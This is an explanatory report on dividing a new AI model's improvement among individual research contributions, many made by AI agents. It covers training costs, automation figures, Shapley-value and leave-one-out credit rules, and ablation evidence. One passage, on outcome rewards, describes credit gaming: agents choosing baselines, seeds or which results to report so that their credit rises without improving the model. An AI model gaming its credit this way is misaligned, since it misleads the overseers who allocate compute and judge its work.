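# Crediting a new AI model's improvement to individual automated research contributions

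## What is a research contribution to a successor model, and why is its value known late?

An AI laboratory improves its models mostly by replacing them. It keeps a training recipe, which is all the code, data and settings that produce a model. Researchers change many parts of the recipe, and the laboratory then trains a new full-size model, called the successor model, with all the accepted changes at once. A contribution is one identifiable change to how the laboratory trains the successor model: a code change, a setting, a dataset, or an experiment that led to a decision.

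Research managers have always wanted to know how much of a successor model's improvement over its predecessor came from any one change. The question matters more now that AI systems make a growing share of these contributions. A laboratory with a good answer could use it to decide which lines of work deserve more computing power, and to train its AI research systems by rewarding them for the changes that helped. But the full-size model does not exist until months after most of the changes are made, and by then they are all mixed together.

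### How a laboratory makes a frontier model

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement of multiplications and additions. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During pre-training, the laboratory sets the parameters by running trillions of tokens of text through the model. After each batch, a procedure called the optimizer adjusts every parameter slightly, in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. The simplest rule is w ← w − ηg, where w is a parameter, g is the slope of the model's error with respect to w, and η sets the step size. Real optimizers are more complex, and researchers keep trying to improve them.

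The usual yardstick during pre-training is validation loss, the model's average error on text that the laboratory kept out of training. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that really came next, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and lower is better. A model that typically gives the right token one chance in eight has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. Cutting the loss by 0.01 raises that typical probability by about one per cent, and a useful change to the recipe may achieve no more than that.

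Pre-training produces a model that predicts text well but is a poor assistant, and post-training turns it into a good one. The laboratory first trains the model on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score is called the reward, and a task together with its scorer is called an environment. For a programming task, the scorer might run a set of hidden tests.

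Researchers test changes on small models because the final pre-training run costs too much to experiment on. They train one model with the change and one without it, called the baseline. Each run starts from a random seed, which fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end with slightly different losses. This spread is called seed noise. A change that beats its baseline in small trials goes on to larger ones, and eventually a person decides whether to merge it into the recipe for the successor.

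OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how AI systems contribute to the company's research, describes the same path. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs during training, and integrate the winning ideas into a core training run. Capabilities advance, the company writes, "when all the steps go right together", and a failure at any step can delay the whole loop. This suggests that it will be hard to assign each step its own share of the result.

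### One optimizer change, from proposal to finished model

Suppose an agent, meaning an AI system that works through a task in many steps and writes and runs code as it goes, proposes a new way of setting the optimizer's step size. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, and model sizes invented for the example but of a realistic order, the runs that could measure the change look like this:

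| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Chip-hours | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 1 billion | 20 billion | 83 | 80 minutes on 64 chips |
| Middle trial | 10 billion | 200 billion | 8,300 | 16 hours on 512 chips |
| Large trial | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 210,000 | 2 days on 4,096 chips |
| Final pre-training | 1 trillion | 33 trillion | 140 million | 8 weeks on 100,000 chips |

The agent writes the code in the morning and finishes a small trial and its baseline by the afternoon. If chips are available, it can repeat both with several seeds the same day. These trials do measure the change's value, but in a model trained with less than a millionth of the final model's computation. The middle and large trials take perhaps another two weeks, including time in the queue. Each gives a better estimate but uses so much more computation than the last that the agent can run fewer repeats.

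OpenAI writes that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue and whether to scale them. If a person then accepts the optimizer change, the laboratory adds it to a candidate recipe with the other accepted changes and trains a mid-sized model using the full recipe. Many of these changes have not been tested together before. The optimizer change may work better or worse with a new data mixture, and a trial of the full recipe cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

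Suppose the wait for the final run takes six weeks, the run itself eight, post-training four and evaluation one. The laboratory learns how good the successor is about five months after the agent's first afternoon. No one can measure what customers care about, such as whether the model writes working software, before then, because post-training builds much of that ability and can also hide or undo differences from pre-training.

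Even this late result reflects the whole recipe. To find out what the optimizer change added, the laboratory would have to perform an ablation, retraining the model with that one component removed or reverted. At full size, this would take another eight weeks and 140 million chip-hours for a single contribution. Testing 200 accepted contributions this way on the same cluster would take about thirty years. In practice, a laboratory therefore has an early measurement of the contribution on a much smaller model and a late measurement of all the contributions together, but no measurement of what the one contribution added to the full-size model.

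Contributions to post-training can be tested sooner, because a researcher can try them on a model that already exists. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, assigned the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to repair unwanted behaviour in an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This allowed the repairs to be tested on a model close to the real product without a second pre-training run. However, the checkpoint still had to go through most of its production post-training, so a repair that worked at that point could weaken later.

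New models also arrive before the value of old contributions is known. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. If some of them share a pre-trained base, the delay for a post-training change is correspondingly short. If an optimizer change takes five months to produce a result, the laboratory may by then have fixed the next recipe and replaced the agent that proposed the change.

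### Contributions that leave nothing to remove

An optimizer change is a convenient example because it is a distinct piece of code that can be removed. Much research doesn't produce such a piece. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, divides the work roughly into scientists' tasks (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting odd results, allocating computing power) and engineers' tasks (writing the code, watching the runs, fixing bugs, building environments, collecting data). An experiment that rules out a bad idea may save a laboratory millions of chip-hours, but it adds nothing to the final recipe that an ablation could remove.

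The same goes for tools and repairs. OpenAI reports anecdotally that agents have become so good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure that one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers. The benefit is presumably real, but it reaches the successor model through dozens of other people's experiments.

It can be unclear where one contribution ends. An employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, far more than he could have made by himself. Somebody has to decide whether to count these as a thousand contributions or one, or whether the credit belongs to the tool that generated them. The choice matters because the value of a single environment is probably too small to detect, even though the value of the whole set might be clear.

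### How much of the research AI systems do now

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. The term comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that the scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. "Leads" is AL4, at which the system can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close direction. In August, more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The share that Claude leads had risen steeply, from under 1 per cent in February according to Mint, or from 1 per cent in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. About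 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures delegated work, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, and doesn't mean that three in four researchers have become unnecessary. Over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a human to step in at least once, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

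Both companies measured themselves. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Toner and colleagues had complained in January that public evidence on the subject depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. These measurements are also releases of that kind, though fuller.

They are also measures of activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This doesn't mean Claude produced 80 per cent of the improvement in the next model, or even 10, because a thousand routine lines may matter less than one changed setting. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code in its own data is easy to count but hard to interpret, because its relation to research progress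 is uncertain.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is an outside attempt to measure results rather than activity. METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and it had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. The commentator thezvi quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI use was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, more by helping human researchers than by working autonomously. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. The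 two numbers cover different people and periods, so dividing one by the other would be misleading, but together they give reason not to treat felt productivity as a measure of progress.

METR tried to estimate only the total credit due to AI assistance, at one company, over a year. Despite access that no other outsider has had, it ended with a wide interval and a hedged "majority". Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much. Five days later the company declared that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress.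 *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Since the total credit due to AI assistance is this hard to estimate, the share due to a single optimizer change will be harder.

### Why anyone would want the number

The everyday use of credit estimates is in allocating resources. Computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, and tens of thousands of agents can propose far more than it has chips for. A record of which kinds of contribution improved past successors would help the laboratory choose among them. Anthropic seems to keep a similar record for its human employees, since the internal data open to METR included "attribution of progress to specific staff", according to the list that thezvi quotes.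 A rough estimate is often enough for allocation, because a manager can average over many projects and consider the estimate alongside other information.

The estimate of a contribution's value must be much more reliable if it is used to train a research system. An outcome reward is a training reward computed from the measured result of the work rather than from a judgement of how it was done. The result of a small programming task is available in seconds, but the natural outcome for research on AI itself is the improvement of the successor, which is known much later. A laboratory that could credit each contribution with its part of that improvement (by one of several competing rules for dividing it) could reinforce whatever the agent did to produce the good ones. Reinforcement learning would then act on the score directly, thousands of times, with no manager to notice that a figure looks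 odd. The goals a system might learn from this training are a separate concern.

The laboratory can measure a contribution's value after training the successor or earlier, in small trials. If it waits for the successor, it gets at most one noisy result every month or two, which reflects all the contributions together. Its estimate of a single contribution's share may be so uncertain that training on it mostly reinforces luck. Small trials provide many rewards within hours, but those rewards are for improving a small model, and the agent can influence much of the measurement. It may choose the baseline, the seeds, the size of the trial and which results to report. A carelessly tuned baseline makes every change compared with it look better. Raising one's credit score without raising the value of the resulting model is called credit gaming, and training gives a system a strong incentive to find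 ways of doing it, whether or not anyone intended that.

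## How can one improvement be divided among many changes?

Even if a laboratory could retrain its successor model at full size with any subset of the accepted contributions, and measure each version exactly, it would still have to choose how to turn those measurements into a credit for each change. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they give different answers.

### Three changes and a gain of nine

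Take a recipe with three accepted changes. A is a new step-size rule, which keeps training steady when a batch of text is unusual. B is a filter that takes garbled documents out of the data, so that fewer batches are unusual in the first place. C arranges the same number of parameters in more layers, which makes the model more capable but harder to train. Write v(S) for the gain over the old recipe when the set of changes S is present, in thousandths of validation loss. The numbers are invented:

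| Changes present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain v | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 9 |

A and B partly do the same job, so together they add 5 rather than 8. C adds nothing by itself because unstable training cancels any gain from the extra layers, but it adds 3 when A is present. Contributions interact when the value of one depends on which others are present.

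A contribution's leave-one-out credit is the gain with every contribution included minus the gain with only that one removed. An ablation of the finished model measures this difference. Without A, the gain would be 5 instead of 9, so A gets 4. B gets 9 − 7 = 2, and C gets 9 − 5 = 4. The three credits add up to 10, which is more than the total gain of 9.

Add-one-in credit is the result of the old recipe with only this contribution added, minus the result of the old recipe alone. Researchers measure this when they test a change against last year's baseline. A and B get 4 each and C gets nothing, so the credits add up to 8.

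A laboratory can also credit each change with how much the recipe improved when that change was merged. If the order was A, B, C, the credits are 4, 1 and 4. These credits always add up to the full 9, because each step starts where the previous one ended, but they depend on the merge order. If B had been merged first, B would have received 4 and A would have received 1, even though the code and the finished model would be the same.

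The Shapley value deals with this by averaging a contribution's marginal gain (what it adds to whatever is already there) over every order in which the contributions could be added. It comes from cooperative game theory, where the contributions would be "players" and a set of them a "coalition". The mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Three changes have six orders:

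| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Many orders repeat the same comparison, so the usual formula runs over sets instead. For n contributions, the credit of contribution i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

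where S runs over every set that doesn't contain i and |S| is the number of contributions in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A, this gives (2 × 4 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 7 + 2 × 4) / 6 = 4, as in the table.

### Where the disagreement comes from

All of these credits use the same error-free measurements, so better measurement would not make them agree. They differ because the rules treat interactions differently. Any v is the sum of what each change adds alone and a correction for each pair, each triple and so on. Here A, B and C add 4, 4 and 0 alone. The corrections are −3 for A with B, +3 for A with C, +1 for B with C and 0 for all three together.

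Leave-one-out credit assigns each correction in full to every change involved in it, while add-one-in credit ignores corrections. Credit by merging order assigns each correction to whichever of the changes involved was merged last. The Shapley value splits each correction equally among them. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) uses this formula in its proof. All four rules would agree if every correction were zero. In this example, B gets 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 by leave-one-out, 4 by add-one-in, 4 − 3 = 1 by the merging order A, B, C, and 4 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 3 by Shapley.

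The sums don't reliably show how large the interactions are. The leave-one-out total differs from the true gain by only 1 because the corrections of −3 and +3 cancel, but B's credit still ranges from 1 to 4.

Each rule is useful for a particular decision. To decide whether to keep the filter in an otherwise unchanged recipe, the laboratory should use the filter's leave-one-out figure, which is 2. If it had time to merge only one change, it should compare the add-one-in figures, on which A and B tie. Economists have long made a similar distinction. Shapley's 1967 paper considers a landlord with a cornfield and peasants who have only their labour. Under pure competition, each peasant earns what the last worker adds at full production, which is leave-one-out credit. Shapley notes that this wage can be higher or lower than the peasant's Shapley value, depending on the shape of the production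 curve.

### The four axioms

People prefer the Shapley value mainly because it is the only rule with certain properties, called axioms. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives the standard list:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the gain of the full set.
- Symmetry: two contributions that add the same amount to every set of the others get the same credit.
- Null player: a contribution that never adds anything gets nothing.
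- Linearity: if the laboratory scores the model by a weighted average of two measures, the credits are the same weighted average of the credits under each measure.

Each of the other rules breaks at least one axiom. Leave-one-out and add-one-in credit break efficiency because their totals are 10 and 8, not 9. Credit by order of merging breaks symmetry because it can give different credit to two identical changes. Giving every contribution an equal third of the 9 would satisfy every axiom except the null-player axiom, since a change that did nothing would get 3.

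Linearity lets a laboratory that cares about both programming and mathematics compute credits for each separately and combine them later. This doesn't work for scores that are not averages, such as whether the model passes a threshold for release.

### What the calculation costs

Leave-one-out and add-one-in credit each take n + 1 training runs for n contributions. The Shapley value requires v for all 2ⁿ combinations, which means 1,048,576 runs for 20 contributions. Full-size runs of eight weeks each would take about 160,000 years one after another. Even with a billion-parameter trial model at 83 chip-hours a run, the total would be 87 million chip-hours, more than 60 per cent of the compute for pre-training the successor.

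Sampling requires far fewer training runs. Researchers can draw a random order of the 20 changes, then train the recipe with the first change, the first two, the first three and so on. Each change's marginal gain is the improvement when it is added. They then repeat this with new random orders and average each change's gains. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, traces the general method to work by Castro and colleagues in 2009. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) confirms that using the same order to measure every change's gain does not weaken the method's error bounds.

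All orders share their first run, the old recipe, and their last, the full one, so 200 orders need at most 200 × 19 + 2 = 3,802 runs. On the billion-parameter model, these would take about 316,000 chip-hours, as much as one and a half of the large trials a laboratory might run anyway before a final decision. At full size, they would still take almost six centuries.

Whether 200 orders are enough depends on how much a contribution's gain varies with the company it is in. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), which applies the method to single training examples, has a guarantee for the worst case. By the inequality in its proof, every credit is within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ if the number of orders T satisfies

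T ≥ (2r² / ε²) ln(2n / δ)

where r is the range of v. For 20 contributions, 95 per cent confidence and an error of a tenth of r, this comes to 1,337 orders, or about 25,000 runs. But if r is the total gain, the average credit is only a twentieth of it, so the permitted error is twice the size of the thing being estimated. Cutting the error to a hundredth of r would take 134,000 orders and 2.5 million runs. That is more than there are combinations.

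The worst case is probably far too pessimistic, because it allows for a change that produces the whole improvement when combined with some changes and does great harm when combined with others. If a contribution's gain varies between orders by about as much as its average credit, sampling 200 orders reduces the standard error to 7 per cent of that credit. Nobody can be sure of this spread before sampling some orders, and none of these figures include seed noise.

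### Changes that cannot run alone

The formula also assumes that every combination of changes can run, but in software many can't. If C, the deeper arrangement, calls a function that A introduced, C crashes without A, so v(C) and v(B, C) can't be measured. Leave-one-out credit has the same problem. Removing A from the finished recipe means removing C as well, so the loss of 9 − 4 = 5 must be credited to A and C together.

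One response is to treat a change that can't run as one that does nothing. In the example, v(C) stays at 0 and v(B, C) falls to 4, the value of B alone. The Shapley credits become 4.33 for A, 2.83 for B and 1.83 for C.

The other is to average only over orders that could happen. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) restates a rule of this kind that Faigle and Kern published in 1992, and points out that the ordinary symmetry axiom can't apply, because it presupposes that every subset is possible. With C always after A, only three of the six orders remain:

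| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 2.33 | 3.67 |

C now gets twice as much credit as under the first response, and more than A. No measurement can decide between the two responses. They differ in which change gets the credit when one makes another possible, and the order-restricted rule credits the later one. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) states this as an axiom: if a group of players is worth something only when complete, all the credit goes to the members that no other member depends on. This is awkward for a laboratory, because a shared library that 30 later changes need, but that improves nothing by itself, would get no credit.

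Researchers have proposed many other ways of restricting or weighting the orders. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026), which assigns credit to the skills of AI agents, describes a 1989 rule by Winter that keeps the members of a group next to each other in every order. This rule would suit a feature spread over several code changes. The paper's own method doesn't weight all feasible orders equally, so it labels each credit with the distribution of orders used to calculate it. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) finds that the way a restriction is treated can change the credits even in a three-player game. When one player can't join first, averaging over the feasible orders gives credits of ½, ¼ and ¼, while another treatment gives different ones.

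Dependencies make the calculation smaller by ruling out some combinations. The example now has six possible combinations instead of eight. If each of 20 changes needed the one before it, there would be only 21 possible combinations and one possible order, so the Shapley value would equal the credit assigned by order of merging.

### Processor parts and data-preparation steps

Computer architects face the same problem when they ask which part of a processor is slowing a program down. In *Concorde*, Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) take a processor running a search workload, with large caches (fast memory close to the core) and a large load queue (the list of pending reads from memory), and cut both to realistic sizes. When they shrink the caches first, the load queue appears to cause about nine times as much of the slowdown as the caches. When they shrink the load queue first,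 the caches appear to cause nearly all of it. The order matters because large caches can make up for a small load queue, and a large load queue for small caches, so the program slows down badly only when both are small. By the Shapley value, both contribute to the slowdown, the caches slightly more.

They then applied the method to a design with 20 adjustable parameters, based on a real processor core, over a large collection of programs. They sampled 200 orders instead of using all 20! possible orders, and 2,000 stretches of each program instead of the whole. This still required about 143 million estimates of speed. They estimate that their usual simulator would have taken about a month to produce these on a 1,024-core server. So they replaced it with Concorde, which combines simple formulas with a small neural network to predict the simulator's output with an average error of about 2 per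 cent. The analysis then took about an hour on a machine-learning server.

This method would be hard to apply to training recipes. It would require fitting a fast model that predicts the gain from any combination of changes, then computing Shapley values from the predictions. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of simulations to train their predictor. By the timings they report, a simulation takes about 37 seconds on one core, whereas even a small language-model trial takes 83 chip-hours. A laboratory would have to fit its predictor to perhaps a few hundred runs, and the predictor would be least reliable for unusual combinations, where the interactions are hardest to guess. Some combinations of code changes would also crash, whereas the simulator can run with any combination of processor parameters.

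*ShapleyPipe* (Chang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem closer to machine-learning research. Before a simple model can learn from a table of data, someone has to prepare the table with steps such as filling in missing values, turning categories into numbers and rescaling columns. The method chooses up to six such steps from a library of 25. The order of the steps affects the result itself, not only the credit. On one clinical dataset, the same three steps gave an accuracy of 0.743 in one order and 0.717 in another. The method therefore assigns credit to a step in a given position, and allows the same step to appear twice.

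Their rules about which steps must come first cut the number of possible pipelines from 309 million to 51 million, which is still far too many to try, so they estimate each credit by averaging over 75 sampled pipelines. They also assume that steps of the same type, such as different ways of rescaling, have similar credits. This lets the program pick a type for each position first and then search only steps of that type. On average, this required training 2,136 models per dataset, compared with 2,845 for sampling alone. When they grouped the steps at random instead of by type, average accuracy over 27 datasets fell from 0.847 to 0.811.

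A simpler baseline, which the paper calls leave-one-out, reached an accuracy of 0.821 with only 150 trained models. Despite its name, it adds whichever step helps most at each point, which is closer to credit by order of merging. Gaining another 2.6 points of accuracy took about 14 times as many training runs. The extra runs were worthwhile here because the whole search took about 20 minutes, but they would be impossible if a single run took eight weeks.

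The result shows that these credits are useful for choosing steps. It is weaker evidence that they divide credit correctly, because Chang and colleagues tested the pipelines and had no true credits to compare with. The credits add up to the average gain over all valid pipelines, most of which nobody would choose, so they don't divide up the gain of the pipeline that someone ends up using.

### Are these the right axioms for causal credit?

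The best argument for the Shapley value is that obvious fixes to the rules that need less compute fail. For example, the leave-one-out credits of 4, 2 and 4 add up to 10, and multiplying them by 0.9 makes them add up to 9. This gives A a credit of 3.6. If B and C then turn out to work better together, so that v(B, C) and v(A, B, C) both rise by 2, A still adds the same amount to every combination. But the leave-one-out credits become 4, 4 and 6, and scaling them down to a total of 11 reduces A's credit to 3.14, while its Shapley value stays at 4.

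Young made this idea an axiom, requiring that a player's credit not fall if its marginal gain in every combination rises or stays the same. He proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this axiom along with efficiency and symmetry. His proof is for games in which separate groups never lose by combining. A and B do lose by combining, but the result holds without that condition. This makes the case for the Shapley value much stronger, since it no longer depends on linearity, the least intuitive of the four axioms. Young's property is close to indispensable for a reward, because a research system should never lose credit for making its change more useful in every combination.

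*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms fix the credits for one set of contributions even when applied only to the games that arise from its own subsets, and to sums and differences of those games. This largely answers another possible objection, that the axioms constrain a rule's behaviour in imaginary games unrelated to the case at hand.

None of this concerns causes. A causal effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under a stated alternative, and the effects of separate changes need not add up to the total improvement. If two changes work only in combination and together produce a gain of 6, removing either one loses 6, so their effects sum to 12. The efficiency axiom comes from problems in which people divide a fixed sum of money. A reward for an AI system is not a share of a fixed sum, so a laboratory may not need the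 credits to match the total.

Symmetry, the requirement that equivalent changes get equal credit, can also cause problems. Suppose one agent fixes a bug in May and another submits an equivalent fix in June. Removing either leaves the other in place, so leave-one-out credit is zero for both, which seems wrong. The Shapley value satisfies symmetry, so it splits the credit equally even though the June fix changed nothing. Crediting changes in the order they were merged would give the May fix all the credit, but it would also penalize an agent whose original work was delayed for a month waiting for chips.

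Another problem with the equal split is that a manager who has only the Shapley credits can't tell whether dropping a change would lose anything. If two interchangeable fixes are worth 6 either singly or together, each gets 3, and the laboratory can drop either one without losing anything. If two changes are worth 6 together and nothing apart, each also gets 3, but dropping either one loses all 6. The leave-one-out figures distinguish the two cases, because they are 0 and 0 in the first and 6 and 6 in the second.

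Shapley's own examples suggest that the value was meant to reflect bargaining power. In one, two traders each have a right-hand glove, a third has a left-hand glove, and a pair sells for a dollar. Competition would push the price of right-hand gloves to zero, but the Shapley value still gives each of their owners about 17 cents, which Shapley explains as credit for their bargaining power. A redundant bug fix has no bargaining power, so this reason for giving credit doesn't apply to it. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, also calls the value an "a priori evaluation" of a player's prospects, meaning one made before the game, whereas a laboratory assigning credit already knows which changes went in.

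A defender can reply that when the agent wrote the step-size rule, it couldn't tell which other changes would end up in the recipe, so it makes sense to credit the agent with the rule's average gain over the recipes that were possible. This seems to me the most promising causal reading, but it doesn't lead to equal weights.

For a recipe with 20 changes, the Shapley value of each change puts half its weight on recipes that contain fewer than half of the other 19, which a laboratory would hardly ever build. Each recipe should instead be weighted by how likely it was to be built.

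Rules with such weights exist. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* reports a theorem by Weber that replaces symmetry with the requirement that no player get negative credit when additions never reduce the total. The rules that satisfy this and the remaining axioms are exactly the averages over orders, with any probabilities. Equal probabilities give the Shapley value, and certainty about one order gives credit by order of merging. If a laboratory thought the orders A, B, C and B, A, C were equally likely and the rest impossible, it would credit A, B and C with 2.5, 2.5 and 4. The axioms don't determine whether those probabilities are right, because that depends on how the laboratory's researchers choose and schedule their work.

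## Do gains measured one at a time add up in a real training recipe?

The choice between these credit rules matters more when contributions interact strongly. Published experiments suggest that interactions are small for changes that only make training faster. For changes to a model's architecture, they can be large enough that the separately measured gains add up to much more than the combined gain.

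### Changes that only affect speed

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its system in which language models write and improve programs, had found a faster kernel for training the company's Gemini models. A kernel is a low-level routine that performs one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two large matrices. The faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent.

A faster kernel is the easiest kind of contribution to credit. It does the same arithmetic apart from rounding, so the finished model should be as good as before, and an engineer only needs to measure the time saved. They can do this by running a few hundred training steps of the full-size model with the old and new kernels. This takes hours rather than eight weeks, and gives a leave-one-out figure for the successor itself.

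Even these gains don't quite add up as percentages. Suppose a kernel takes 5 per cent of each training step and a new version takes a fifth less time, which saves 1 per cent of the step. If another contribution then halves the time taken by everything else, the same kernel saves nearly 2 per cent. The saving in seconds doesn't change, so credits in seconds add up, at least when the parts of a step run one after another. If a chip computes while it waits for data from other chips, a faster kernel may save nothing.

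Many changes that speed up training also affect how well the model learns. Andrej Karpathy maintains a small open training recipe called nanochat, and records the shortest time anyone has taken to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, using the recipe on eight chips. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the main change in the second record was to do most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers. Each step took less time but taught the model slightly less, and the record fell from 3.04 to 2.91 hours. The same run also used a deeper model and fewer training tokens per parameter, so the 4.3 per cent reduction can't be credited to the 8-bit numbers alone.

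### Removing parts of a small Transformer

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, since revised) reports the most direct test of whether gains combine. The researchers took a small Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. They retuned the learning rate, the optimizer's step size, for each version.

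They express each result as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a change cuts the computation needed to reach a fixed performance. If the older version needs computation C to reach a certain loss and the newer one needs C′, the gain is C / C′. The fixed performance was a validation loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. These were the gains:

| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
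|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the non-linear step between multiplications) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Positional encoding (how the model represents word order) | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Place of normalization (rescaling that keeps numbers in range) | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | under 1.05 |
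| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |

Forecasters usually assume that gains measured separately multiply, so that a twofold and a threefold gain make a sixfold one. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, positional encoding, normalization and schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The predicted gain was 21.7 times, and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

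The second comparison adds less evidence than it seems to. The prediction includes a factor of about 6.1 (21.7 / 3.55) for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, and the measured factor for that step is 5.9 (7.9 / 1.33). Nearly all the shortfall therefore comes from the same four changes as in the first comparison.

The size of the shortfall also depends on how the gains are measured. The combined gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across models of many sizes, while the single gains apparently come from individual training runs. Gundlach and colleagues mention in a footnote that individual runs would give combined gains of 2.7 and 5.9. For the four changes, the combined gain would then be 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. For the LSTM, the step to the Retro Transformer would be worth only 5.9 / 2.7 = 2.2, so the predicted gain would be about 3.55 × 2.2 = 7.8, compared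 with 5.9. Multiplying the single gains therefore overstates the combined gain by a factor of somewhere between 1.3 and 2.7.

These models are tiny. At a loss of 5.3, a model typically gives the right token one chance in 200, and training one to that point takes about 10¹⁵ operations, or 2.5 seconds on the chip assumed earlier in this report. (Gundlach and colleagues also ran experiments on how gains change with scale, a separate question.)

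These gains came from removing components one at a time. Gains measured this way add up to too little when changes do the same job, like the step-size rule and the data filter in the earlier example, and to too much when changes depend on each other. Here they add up to too much, which suggests that the four changes depend on each other. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T.

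### Paying by single ablation

Suppose a laboratory gives contributors one point for every doubling of efficiency that an ablation attributes to their change. The two normalization changes together earn about one point, the rotary encoding earns half a point, and all four parts of the recipe earn 1.83 points in total. The actual improvement was 1.43 doublings when measured from individual runs, or 0.41 when measured from the fitted curves. The laboratory therefore awards 28 per cent too many points by the first measure, and more than four times as many as it should by the second.

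Some changes get more excess credit than others. A change that works equally well in any recipe gets exactly the credit it deserves. A change that many others rely on also gets credit for their gains, and they get credit for its gain. Gundlach and colleagues scale down all the individual gains proportionally to match the combined total, which is reasonable for a historical chart. If rewards were set this way, a contributor could lose credit because two other people's changes started to work better together, which is the fault described in the previous section.

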